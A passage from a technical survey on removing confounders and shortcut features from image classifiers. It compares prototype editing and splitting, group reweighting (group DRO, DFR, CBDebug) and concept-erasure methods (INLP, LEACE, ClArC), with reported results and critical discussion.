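Editing the prototypes alone lowered accuracy by 14 to 27 percentage points. After retraining, five of the six networks were 0.8 to 2.0 points more accurate than before editing, and the sixth, DenseNet-161, was slightly less accurate. An ensemble of the six corrected networks was 1.5 points more accurate than an ensemble of the six originals.

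Some of these gains may come from the additional training rather than the better prototypes. Li and colleagues do not report results for the original networks trained for the same additional time, which would have shown how much. On photographs of 196 car models, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.0 points in all six networks, though the additional training may also explain some of this increase.

An earlier version of the work, Netzorg, Li and Yu (2023), *Improving Prototypical Part Networks with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, had less favourable results. The researchers rated the heatmaps themselves, and two of the four bird networks lost about one percentage point of accuracy even after retraining. They also counted how many of a prototype's five closest training patches came from other species. The average fell from 2.8 to 1.5 in a VGG-19 with five prototypes per species, but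 it stayed at about 4 in a ResNet-34, so prototypes can move onto the bird without becoming specific to one species.

The rise in average reward is weak evidence of improvement, because R3 selects prototypes by that same reward. Activation precision, which rose from 73% to 87% on average, is better evidence because it depends on the bird outlines and not on the reward model.

The two measures rank the networks differently. The original ResNet-34 had the highest activation precision of the six networks but the second-lowest reward. Li and colleagues explain that activation precision uses only the top 5% of the map, whereas raters and the reward model respond to a much larger coloured area. The reward model may also have been less reliable on some backbones because, according to the slides, the rated heatmaps came from a single pretrained ProtoPNet.

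### Whether the background returns during retraining

The retraining step has no penalty on background, so the ordinary loss could bring the removed confounders back, but this doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. Average activation precision was 86.1% just before retraining and 86.8% after it. Precision fell in two networks, by 1.1 points in the VGG-19 with ten prototypes per species and by 0.2 points in the ResNet-50. Precision may have stayed stable because of where the prototypes started. A prototype on a bird's head already matches many photographs of its species, so moving it to the background would do little to reduce the loss unless the background predicted the species much better.

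Some prototypes could still have relapsed without much effect on the average over all 2,000. If 40 of them had moved from the bird to the background, the average would have fallen by at most 2 points, and improvements in other prototypes could have offset that. The result also provides little evidence about strong confounders, because Li and colleagues did not plant one or test their networks on birds with shuffled backgrounds.

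They nevertheless conclude that there is no long-term trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their supporting curve shows accuracy dipping and then recovering as interpretability rises, but they label it qualitative. The conclusion fits most of their networks on these two collections, but it would not hold for test images that share a strong confounder with the training images.

Donnelly and colleagues left R3 out of their comparison of editing methods on the network with coloured squares, so nobody seems to have tested how well R3's corrections survive a strong confounder.

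### Why mixed prototypes are hard to remove

R3's raters judge one photograph at a time, so a prototype that highlights a wing in one photograph and a head in the next can receive top ratings for both, even though it has no single meaning. The original *PIP-Net* paper illustrates such mixing with a toy data set in which one class consists of images with a sun or a dog. An older prototype network can use a single prototype for both, whereas PIP-Net learned one for each. On real photographs, PIP-Net does not always keep concepts separate.

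Mixing makes removal harder when only one of the two concepts is unwanted. The example below uses illustrative numbers for a PIP-Net with three prototypes. The prototype for an albatross head has a weight of 2 for "albatross", a mixed prototype for wings and sky has a weight of 3 for "albatross", and the prototype for an auklet bill has a weight of 3 for "auklet". The first photograph shows an albatross on grass with its head turned away, and the activations are 0.1 for the head, 0.9 for the mixed prototype and 0.1 for the bill. The second shows an auklet against the sky, and the activations are 0, 0.9 and 0.8 in the same order. Each cell gives the albatross score, then the auklet score.

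| Network | Albatross on grass | Auklet against the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.9 / 0.3, right | 2.7 / 2.4, wrong |
| Mixed prototype disabled | 0.2 / 0.3, wrong | 0 / 2.4, right |
| Mixed prototype split, sky half disabled | 2.9 / 0.3, right | 0 / 2.4, right |

Disabling the mixed prototype corrects the classification of the second photograph but also removes the wing evidence needed to classify the first photograph correctly. Splitting the prototype beforehand lets the user discard only the sky.

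### How YoursProtoP splits a prototype

Michalski and colleagues developed YoursProtoP to make PIP-Net's explanations clearer, not specifically to remove confounders. Splitting a prototype takes three steps:

1. The software adds a new channel to the network as a copy of the mixed one, with the same weights in the final layer.
2. A person, or an automatic procedure, sorts the mixed prototype's most activated patches into two concepts, here wing and sky. The software adds a reference set of patches that strongly activate other prototypes.
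3. The software trains the two copies to respond to different concepts and keeps the rest of the network frozen.

The loss depends on the set to which a patch belongs. In these formulas, p₁ is the activation of the channel meant for wings and p₂ that of the channel meant for sky:

- for a wing patch, −log(p₁);
- for a sky patch, −log(p₂);
- for a reference patch, 2 · [max(0, −log(1 − p₁) − 0.1) + max(0, −log(1 − p₂) − 0.1)].

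PIP-Net's channel activations sum to 1 on each patch, so on a wing patch where the mixed channel had an activation close to 1, the two copies start at about 0.5 each, which gives a loss of 0.69. Raising p₁ towards 1 brings the loss towards 0 and also lowers p₂ towards 0, so the loss needs no separate term to stop the sky channel from activating on wings. The reference patches prevent both channels from expanding to unrelated features, and their part of the loss is zero once both activations are below about 0.095.

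After the split, the software gives the two channels new random weights in the final layer and trains those weights for one epoch. If the sky predicts a class in the training data, its channel will probably receive a positive weight again, so a user who wants to remove the sky should set that weight to 0 after this training. Michalski and colleagues did not test such a removal.

### Choosing which prototypes to split

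A PIP-Net can have hundreds of prototypes, so YoursProtoP also suggests which ones to split. For each prototype, it compares the feature vectors of the most activated patches and links those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. It then looks for cliques, groups in which every patch is linked to every other. A prototype with two separate cliques of at least two patches each counts as inconsistent. The software ranks these prototypes by how different the two cliques are, and in the tests on real photographs it split the top ten.

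This procedure can find a mixture only if the backbone represents it as two groups. If wing patches and sky patches had nearly the same feature vectors, the procedure would link them all and the prototype would look consistent.

Sorting patches also can't help when every patch contains both concepts. For example, a prototype for the edge of a wing against the sky has no pure wing or sky patches to separate. One example from Michalski and colleagues has a similar limitation. They split a prototype in FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, into one for legs and another for a red wing together with a leg.

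### Tests of splitting

FunnyBirds has 50 classes built from 26 body parts, with exact masks for every part, so the researchers could measure automatically how many combinations of parts each prototype showed. The split prototypes became purer, with the largest gains from the first few splits, but accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

On the 200 bird species of CUB-200, ten automatic splits left accuracy at 84.3%. Purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90. One of the paper's tables lists these values as whole-network averages, but ten splits could not have raised the average that much. A PIP-Net for these species uses about 495 prototypes. Even if ten prototypes with a purity of 0 became twenty with a purity of 1, the average would only reach 0.86. According to the text, the improvement is for the selected channels alone,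 which is more plausible. The 0.90 therefore does not show that the whole network became purer than other prototype networks.

Michalski and colleagues also recruited 54 people through Prolific, 18 for each of three photo collections: birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Each participant saw the ten prototypes that the software ranked as most mixed. Participants decided whether each prototype was inconsistent, sorted the patches of the inconsistent ones, and compared each original with its two new prototypes.

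| | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes that participants called inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| New prototypes that they called more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between participants on sorting patches | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Agreement between participants and software | 92% | 78% | 54% |
| Average time in minutes and seconds | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |
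| Average number of decisions | 120 | 113 | 95 |

Participants mostly agreed with the software about birds and cars, but the study design probably favoured the method. All ten prototypes were suspected mixtures, so the study doesn't show how often people would call an ordinary prototype inconsistent. In the final comparison, participants saw on screen which group of images the software had generated from their own sorting, which may have encouraged them to prefer it.

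The low agreement on cats and dogs may mean that those prototypes mixed more than two concepts, as Michalski and colleagues suggest. YoursProtoP separates only two at a time, though a user could split the results again.

### Reusable ratings and fresh judgements

R3 needs most of its human work at the start. Six ratings for each of the 500 training heatmaps make 3,000 judgements. These would take about five hours at 6 seconds each, the pace of the participants who judged highlighted patches for Bontempelli and colleagues. The reward model can then score any number of prototypes, including those of a network retrained later.

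Gerstenberger and colleagues needed new judgements in every round. Their count of about 350 clicks includes only the rejections. A real user would have to look at all 2,000 prototypes in each of the five rounds, which would take about 17 hours at the same pace. YoursProtoP takes six to ten minutes for ten prototypes because the software has already chosen them, but the sorted patches apply only to those prototypes.

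R3 can lower accuracy when it has too few ratings. The uncorrected ensemble of bird networks had an accuracy of 82.9%, while the corrected ensemble had 77.7% with 100 rated heatmaps, 80.2% with 200, and 83.1% with 300. The ratings also apply to only one kind of image, so Li and colleagues had to train a new reward model for cars.

A reward model is less suited to removing one particular concept. It receives a photograph and a heatmap but no class label, so it cannot directly learn that snow is acceptable evidence for "winter" but not for "wolf". A rare confounder may also be almost absent from the ratings. In the Duke network with coloured squares, for example, a random sample of 500 heatmaps, each from one prototype, would contain only about nine clear examples of a square. The reward model would probably still give a low reward to a heatmap that highlights a square in the background, because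 the highlighted area misses the bird, but it could easily fail to do so for a square on a wing.

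## Retraining on corrected or reweighted data

The edits described so far leave the training images unchanged, so the confounder still predicts the class and the model can relearn it in later training. Another approach is to change the images, or how much each one counts in training, and then retrain the model. This approach works for any image classifier, with or without prototypes.

### Correcting the images

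A developer can remove a confounder that occupies a definite place, such as a watermark or a coloured square, by finding it in every image and filling the gap. The filling must not become a confounder itself. If grey rectangles cover the watermarks on horse pictures and appear in no others, they predict "horse" just as well as the watermarks did. Image generators can fill gaps more convincingly. *DDB* (2025) uses one to repaint parts of training images so that the confounder is less correlated with the class, and discards poor results.

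A developer can also add the confounder to the other classes. If a fifth of the horse pictures carry a watermark, pasting it into a fifth of the pictures in every other class makes it useless for recognising horses. The developer needs a realistic copy of the confounder and an estimate of how common it is, but doesn't have to find the images that already contain it. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same idea to counter their compression traces. The method works less well if every image of a class contains the confounder, because every other image would then need it too, and the network would never learn to classify images without it.

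Masking everything except the object deals with all background confounders at once, as does a pixel penalty that uses object masks. But masking also requires an outline of the object in every new image, because the network was trained on images without backgrounds.

Some confounders cannot be cut out at all. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods on three of them:

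- In microscope images of breast cancer tissue, the stain looks pink at one hospital and purple at another, and one hospital supplied most of the cancer cases. The stain colours the cells that the network has to examine.
- In portraits sorted by hair colour, gender predicts "blond", and it shows in the whole face.
- Ovarian follicles are "primordial" or "growing" depending on their layers of cells, but growing follicles are usually larger.

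The follicle images already had masks over the surrounding tissue. A network trained on them still classified only 48.1% of images correctly in its worst combination of stage and size, compared with 84.5% overall. Scaling all follicles to the same diameter might not help either, because the cells of larger follicles would then look smaller.

### Reweighting with group labels

Reweighting changes how much each image influences training without changing the images themselves. It requires group labels, which record each image's class and whether the confounder is present. With two classes and one confounder, there are four groups. The group sizes in this example come from Waterbirds, a synthetic benchmark that combines birds with land or water backgrounds, and the losses are illustrative.

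| Group | Training images | Loss if the network uses the background | Loss if it uses the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 1.80 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 2.40 | 0.30 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **Average over all images** | | **0.14** | **0.17** |
| **Worst group** | | **2.40** | **0.30** |
| **Average if all groups count equally** | | **1.08** | **0.23** |

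Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. The two groups with misleading backgrounds make up only 5% of the data, so the classifier learns to rely on the background.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

minimise over all networks: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

By this standard, the bird does better, at 0.30 against 2.40. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical version, which trains on all groups at every step but gives more weight to those with high losses so far. On its own, this fails in large networks because they can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land. That group's training loss then falls almost to zero, but the network doesn't learn to recognise new examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong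 penalty on large network weights or stopped training early, and worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method that needs less computation. DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on a small set in which the confounder does not predict the class. In the example, this set could be 56 images from each group. The refit takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for large networks. Refitting a ProtoPNet's final layer after a deletion is different because it uses the confounded data.

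Both methods need images from every group. If every training photograph of an auklet contains a blue square, the group "auklet without a square" is empty, and there are no images to give more weight. The COVID-19 X-rays of DeGrave and colleagues have the same problem, because all positive images came from different sources than the negative ones. In such cases, someone has to correct the images or collect new ones.

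### How these methods compare today

Group DRO and DFR are now standard baselines, and they still do well on large benchmarks with reliable labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy for group DRO of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives more weight to images that a first network misclassified, reached 86.7% and 81.1%. But MAPLE, which also needs no group labels for the training images, reached 91.7% and 88.0%, so group DRO now has little advantage from using those labels.

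Earlier research had suggested that refitting the last layer helps even when the refitting data is as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement with such data, but large improvements when the data was better balanced. DFR, which refits on equal-sized groups, remained the best of the refitting methods they discuss. They also note that refitting can work only if the network has already learned the relevant features during ordinary training.

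Results are worse when data are scarce. Delzer and Bender used 800 training images for most tasks, and in the versions shown here, 98% of the images in each class had the same confounder value. That left eight training images in each rare group. The exception is the follicle collection, which they used unaltered. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups when the methods received the true group labels.

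| Task and confounder | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer in tissue; stain colour | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage; follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

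Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) corrects the training data. An image generator alters each training image until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has also changed. If it has not, the alteration affected only something irrelevant to the class, so CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The method needs no group labels and can create images for groups that have no training images.

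The comparison favours CFKD, which Bender helped to develop. The teacher was a second network trained on unbiased data, so CFKD had information the other methods lacked. DFR had only 32 images for refitting in most tasks. These came from the original training set, and the network usually classified them perfectly already, leaving almost no error to correct. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it came close to CFKD. In a version of the tissue task with only one rare group, CFKD brought no improvement, while DFR raised the average from 75.4% to 81.8%.

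### The cost of group labels

Group labels are easy to obtain if a database records the confounder, such as the hospital an image came from. Reweighting can then address differences that heatmaps do not show, such as stain colour. Without such records, someone has to label the images.

Delzer and Bender tried to automate the labelling with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps. It worked almost perfectly for background brightness, but they could not get usable labels for four of their nine data sets. Only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group of the smiling portraits belonged there. On the blond portraits, the clusters reflected background colour instead of gender. Even in the successful cases, a person usually had to draw the cluster boundaries by hand.

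Developers also need group labels to choose among trained networks. According to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model, including those that train without it. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images per rare group in most tasks, so one prediction changed that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

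The problem gets worse with several confounders, because each one splits the groups again. Seven confounders that can each be present or absent produce 128 combinations, or 256 groups with two classes. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists this growth as a basic limit of methods like DFR, along with two others: labels are hard to get, and a few images cannot represent a whole group.

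### CBDebug: from marked concepts to weighted images

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) obtains the labels from the network itself. Its method, CBDebug, is for concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a set of understandable concepts and predict the class from those scores, usually with a linear layer. The paper treats PIP-Net as a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are its prototypes. The other model it tests, Post-hoc CBM, uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to score named concepts such as "hooked beak" and "beach".

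A person first marks the unwanted concepts, and the software sets their weights to zero. Retraining then has three steps:

1. **Label.** The software records how strongly each marked concept activates on every training image. These activations replace group labels, so nobody has to label individual images.
2. **Reweight.** It shuffles the class labels among the images, which breaks any link between concept and class. A small classifier learns to distinguish the shuffled pairs of activations and class labels from the real ones. If it gives a real pair a probability η of being shuffled, that image's weight is η / (1 − η).
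3. **Augment.** It adds unwanted concepts to images with low weights and keeps their class labels. For PIP-Net, it pastes in five patches that strongly activate marked prototypes. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends in a picture of a marked concept at 25% strength.

In Waterbirds, random shuffling would produce about 825 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 real ones. An ideal classifier would therefore give such an image a probability of 825/881, or 0.94, and a weight of 14.7. The last column shows the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user's feedback.

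| Group | Weight that makes background and class independent | Average weight in CBDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.6 |

These weights reduce the confounding but do not remove it. They raise the share of waterbirds on land from 5% to about 39%, but lower the share of landbirds on land only from 95% to 88%. The background would stop predicting the class only if the two shares were equal. Augmentation removes some of the remaining confounding by adding the confounder to other classes. But the software picks which of the marked concepts to add at random, so a waterbird on water may be given more water.

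### Results of CBDebug

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for both models on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, in which cats and dogs appear indoors or outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy as percentages with standard deviations. "Retraining" means ordinary fine-tuning on the unchanged data after concept removal. Learning from Failure, like JTT, uses no human feedback.

| Method | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs |
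|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal only | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Removal and retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 | – | – |
| JTT | 71.7 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 1.6 | – | – |
| Learning from Failure | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 1.4 | – | – |
| CBDebug, reweighting only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
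| CBDebug, augmentation only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

Removal alone slightly helped PIP-Net but badly damaged Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net used 100 to 200 concepts, so others could replace the removed ones, whereas Post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30 and left many relevant concepts unused.

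PIP-Net lost most of the gains from removal after ordinary retraining, and seems to have relapsed into using unwanted concepts. The relapse is easier to see in Post-hoc CBM because its concepts are named. After users removed "beach", "sea" and similar concepts, retraining brought in "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. After CBDebug, all the leading concepts for both classes described birds.

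CBDebug clearly did best for PIP-Net on birds. On cats and dogs, it beat removal alone by 2.3 points, which could be chance given only six sessions and standard deviations of about 3 points. It beat Learning from Failure by only 1.3 points.

Enouen and Galhotra found no improvement from adding ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss to PIP-Net, which adds to the doubts raised by the Duke comparison. This is weak evidence about the loss in an ordinary ProtoPNet, because PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors for the loss to push away, and Enouen and Galhotra do not report what weight they gave it.

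The researchers also had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, mark the concepts for Post-hoc CBM. On CelebA, with hair colour as the class and gender as the confounder, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Afterwards, the leading concepts for dark hair still included "granite", "mirror" and "house". On skin lesions, AUROC rose from 0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.58.

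Unlike in ProtoPDebug, users can mark a concept only for the whole task, not for a single class.

### Comparison with editing prototypes

| Method | Supervision | Computing | Must someone know the confounder beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting images | Masks, or a way to remove or copy the confounder | A full training run | Yes, except when masking backgrounds |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training images | Often several hundred epochs | Yes |
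| DFR | Group labels for a small balanced set | Minutes | Yes |
| CBDebug | A person marks concepts | For PIP-Net, 30 more epochs after an original 60 | No, if a concept shows it |
| Editing the final layer | A person marks prototypes | Seconds to minutes per edit | No, if a prototype shows it |

The time for group DRO comes from Delzer and Bender, whose longest runs took less than two hours because their data sets were small. Training for several hundred epochs on a large data set would take a lot of compute.

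The methods also differ in how easily a person can check the result. Retraining an ordinary network produces no list of what it now relies on, so a developer has to measure accuracy in each group, which again takes labels. A retrained prototype network can be inspected, but its prototypes may have changed, so a developer has to inspect them all again. Editing the final layer leaves the prototypes unchanged, so only their weights need checking. DFR could offer this advantage too if applied to a ProtoPNet, since the new weights would show which prototypes had lost influence.

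### Features that the confounder crowded out

The strongest argument for retraining is that it can teach the network something new. Training on clean photographs can help a class whose prototypes all represent the confounder, which editing the final layer cannot do. Bontempelli and colleagues showed this with networks trained on images without the confounding squares.

CBDebug's results for PIP-Net support the argument that retraining can teach a network new features, because the whole network kept training. On birds, worst-group accuracy ended 5 points higher than with removal alone, and prototypes for bird parts replaced two that had shown bamboo. Post-hoc CBM gained much more on birds, 26 points, but only its linear layer changed, so the improvement came from concepts that CLIP could already score, not from new features.

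Delzer and Bender's results also suggest that a network often represents a feature its classifier neglects. They report that CFKD retrained only the last layer, yet raised accuracy on the brightness task from 51.1% to 94.5%. The frozen layers must therefore have already represented the small square's brightness, although the original classifier almost ignored it. DFR retrained the same layer but reached only 52.1%, so it must have lacked suitable data.

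A balanced refit can help a developer decide whether to retrain the whole network. If the refit restores accuracy in the rare groups, the network had already learned the features needed to classify them. A failure is evidence that those features are missing only if the refit used enough images the network had not already memorised.

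## Erasing a concept from the network's internal features

Concept erasure changes a classifier's features, whereas refitting the last layer changes only how the classifier uses them and leaves the confounder in place. A developer finds a direction in feature space that tracks the concept, then alters every feature vector so that the direction no longer carries information about it. This works on any network whose internal activations the developer can read and change. Much of the research comes from language processing, where the usual aim is to stop a model from using gender or race.

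### Finding the direction

Been Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) to test which concepts a network responds to. A developer collects images with the concept and images without it, runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weight vector is the CAV.

The direction that best separates the two sets can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the features. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the concept raises only the first. The best linear classifier weights them in the ratio 1 to −0.8, because subtracting the second feature cancels variation they share. Its CAV points about 39 degrees away from the true direction, so removing it would also alter the second feature, which the concept does not affect.

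Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, measured this error by adding an artefact to images and recording how the activations changed. In a VGG-16 network, CAVs from the usual regression methods had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the average change. A "signal-CAV", which uses the covariance between each feature and the concept label, scored above 0.9. For a concept that is either present or absent, the signal-CAV points from the average activation vector for images without the concept to the average for images with it. Every type of CAV highlighted the added artefacts about equally well in heatmaps, so the heatmaps did not reveal the difference.

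### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP). "Projection" here means deleting the part of a vector that lies along some direction, and has nothing to do with the ProtoPNet training step of the same name. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, takes its weight vector w, and replaces every feature vector x with

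x′ = x − w · (wᵀx) / (wᵀw)

That classifier can no longer detect the concept, but another one may still detect it along a different direction. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the altered vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier could at first distinguish words with male associations from words with female ones perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, so most of the information had survived in a form that linear classifiers cannot use. Learning the directions from data still reduced linear accuracy more than choosing them by hand. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after deleting ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between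 "he" and "she".

How much erasing a concept harms the main task depends on how strongly the concept correlates with the class. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of tweets and varied the share of positive tweets written by Black authors. They measured bias as the difference in the share of correctly classified tweets between two groups of authors.

| Share of positive tweets by Black authors | Accuracy before and after INLP | Gap between groups before and after |
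|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76%, 75% | 0.19, 0.16 |
| 60% | 78%, 74% | 0.29, 0.22 |
| 70% | 81%, 66% | 0.38, 0.24 |
| 80% | 84%, 67% | 0.45, 0.15 |

If the test tweets had the same imbalance as the training tweets, some of the lost accuracy came from the shortcut and was not worth keeping. The rest was lost because the erasure damaged features that the classifier needed.

INLP also deletes more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with deleting only the direction between the two group averages. The single deletion hid the concept from linear classifiers about as well and changed the neighbourhoods of unrelated words less, although INLP did better on one standard test of biased word associations.

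### The condition for linear erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) explains why one deletion can be enough. It proves that no linear predictor of a concept can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the average feature vector is the same for every value of the concept. Equivalently, every feature has zero covariance with the concept label. The result holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy.

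One half of the proof uses the fact that, when the loss is convex, replacing every example with its group's average never increases a linear predictor's expected loss. If the group averages are equal, the replacements are all identical, so the predictor can do no better on them than a constant. It therefore can't beat a constant on the original examples either.

Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, by mean squared distance. For a concept that is present or absent, its formula reduces to

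x′ = x − g · [gᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [gᵀΣ⁻¹g]

where g is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example with two correlated features, measured from their averages, an ordinary projection sets the first feature to 0, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second feature, a change of only 0.36. It keeps the part of the first feature that can be predicted from the second, because the second has no linear connection with the concept.

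The difference in dimensions deleted is larger for concepts with many values. In a test on removing 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still do better than guessing. An earlier method, RLACE, performed nearly as well as LEACE in a test on gender but took around 100 times as long. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as an adversarial game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a transformation of limited rank trained to prevent this.

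### Gaps in the guarantee

Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict people's professions. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in the share of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. The yellow square on stop signs similarly returned when Gautam and colleagues refitted a final layer.

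The guarantee allows this because it covers the data as a whole, not each class separately. Suppose a feature averages +1 for albatrosses against the sky and −1 for albatrosses elsewhere, with the values reversed for auklets. If all four groups are the same size, the averages with and without sky are both 0, so LEACE changes nothing. Within either species, however, the feature still separates images with sky from those without. Ravfogel and colleagues had already adjusted INLP for this problem by training each round's classifier on examples from a single class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) develops a version of the condition that applies within each class of the main task.

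The same paper points out that a linear score can still help rank images by whether they contain the concept, even when the averages with and without it are equal. Suppose a feature is 0 in all images without the concept, while in images with it the feature is +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, and logistic regression would give the feature no weight. But a developer who sets a threshold at 0.5 by hand would sort 95% of a balanced collection correctly.

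SPLINCE, a successor, meets the LEACE condition but also preserves the covariance between the features and the class label, so erasure harms the main task less. This cannot work when the concept and the class coincide perfectly, as the blue square and the auklets do. Equalizing the average features of images with and without the square also equalizes them between auklets and the other classes, which leaves a linear classifier with no evidence for auklets. In that case erasure, like reweighting, needs examples that separate the two, such as the same photographs with and without the square.

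*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and moves each vector along that network's gradient. This targets nonlinear traces of the concept and avoids deleting whole dimensions. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose. Researchers also use erasure to explain models, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) compares three procedures for doing so. One expresses an image's feature vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, sets the unwanted concept's weight to zero and rebuilds the vector from the rest.

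### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, applied concept directions to confounders in image classifiers. Their framework, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), has two versions. The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no further training. It inserts a step after a chosen layer that replaces each activation vector x with

x′ = x − v(vᵀx) + v(vᵀz)

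where v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the artefact. Every image then has the same value along v, the one typical of clean images, and keeps its values in all other directions. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, does the reverse. It adds the artefact to the activations of random images from all classes while the later layers continue to train, so that the artefact stops predicting any one class.

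The best layer for erasing an artefact depends on the artefact. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the outline of a laptop lid was easier to remove from an earlier layer, while the mannequin heads in pictures of stoles were easier to remove from a later one.

Anders and colleagues also tested P-ClArC on skin lesion images with the coloured patches that misled Nauta and colleagues' PIP-Net. Adding the CAV to the activations of a late layer lowered the average probability of the true class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "benign mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. P-ClArC returned them to about 0.96 and 0.52. This recovery is limited evidence for the method, because the test added the same direction that P-ClArC removes. Nauta and colleagues tested the correction more directly by pasting actual patches into malignant images. Anders and colleagues also support their result with heatmaps of unaltered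 images, which show that P-ClArC reduced the influence of the patches and increased that of the moles.

On photographs of faces, the correction went too far. The classifier had learned that shirt collars indicate men. After the researchers added the collar direction and then applied P-ClArC, the average probability of "male" was 0.40, down from 0.51 at the start. The CAV had apparently also captured visible ears, which often appear together with collars. It came from pictures of men only, and in some pictures of women the correction failed to reduce the collar's influence. Overall accuracy was 94.0% before the edit and fell afterward.

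### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

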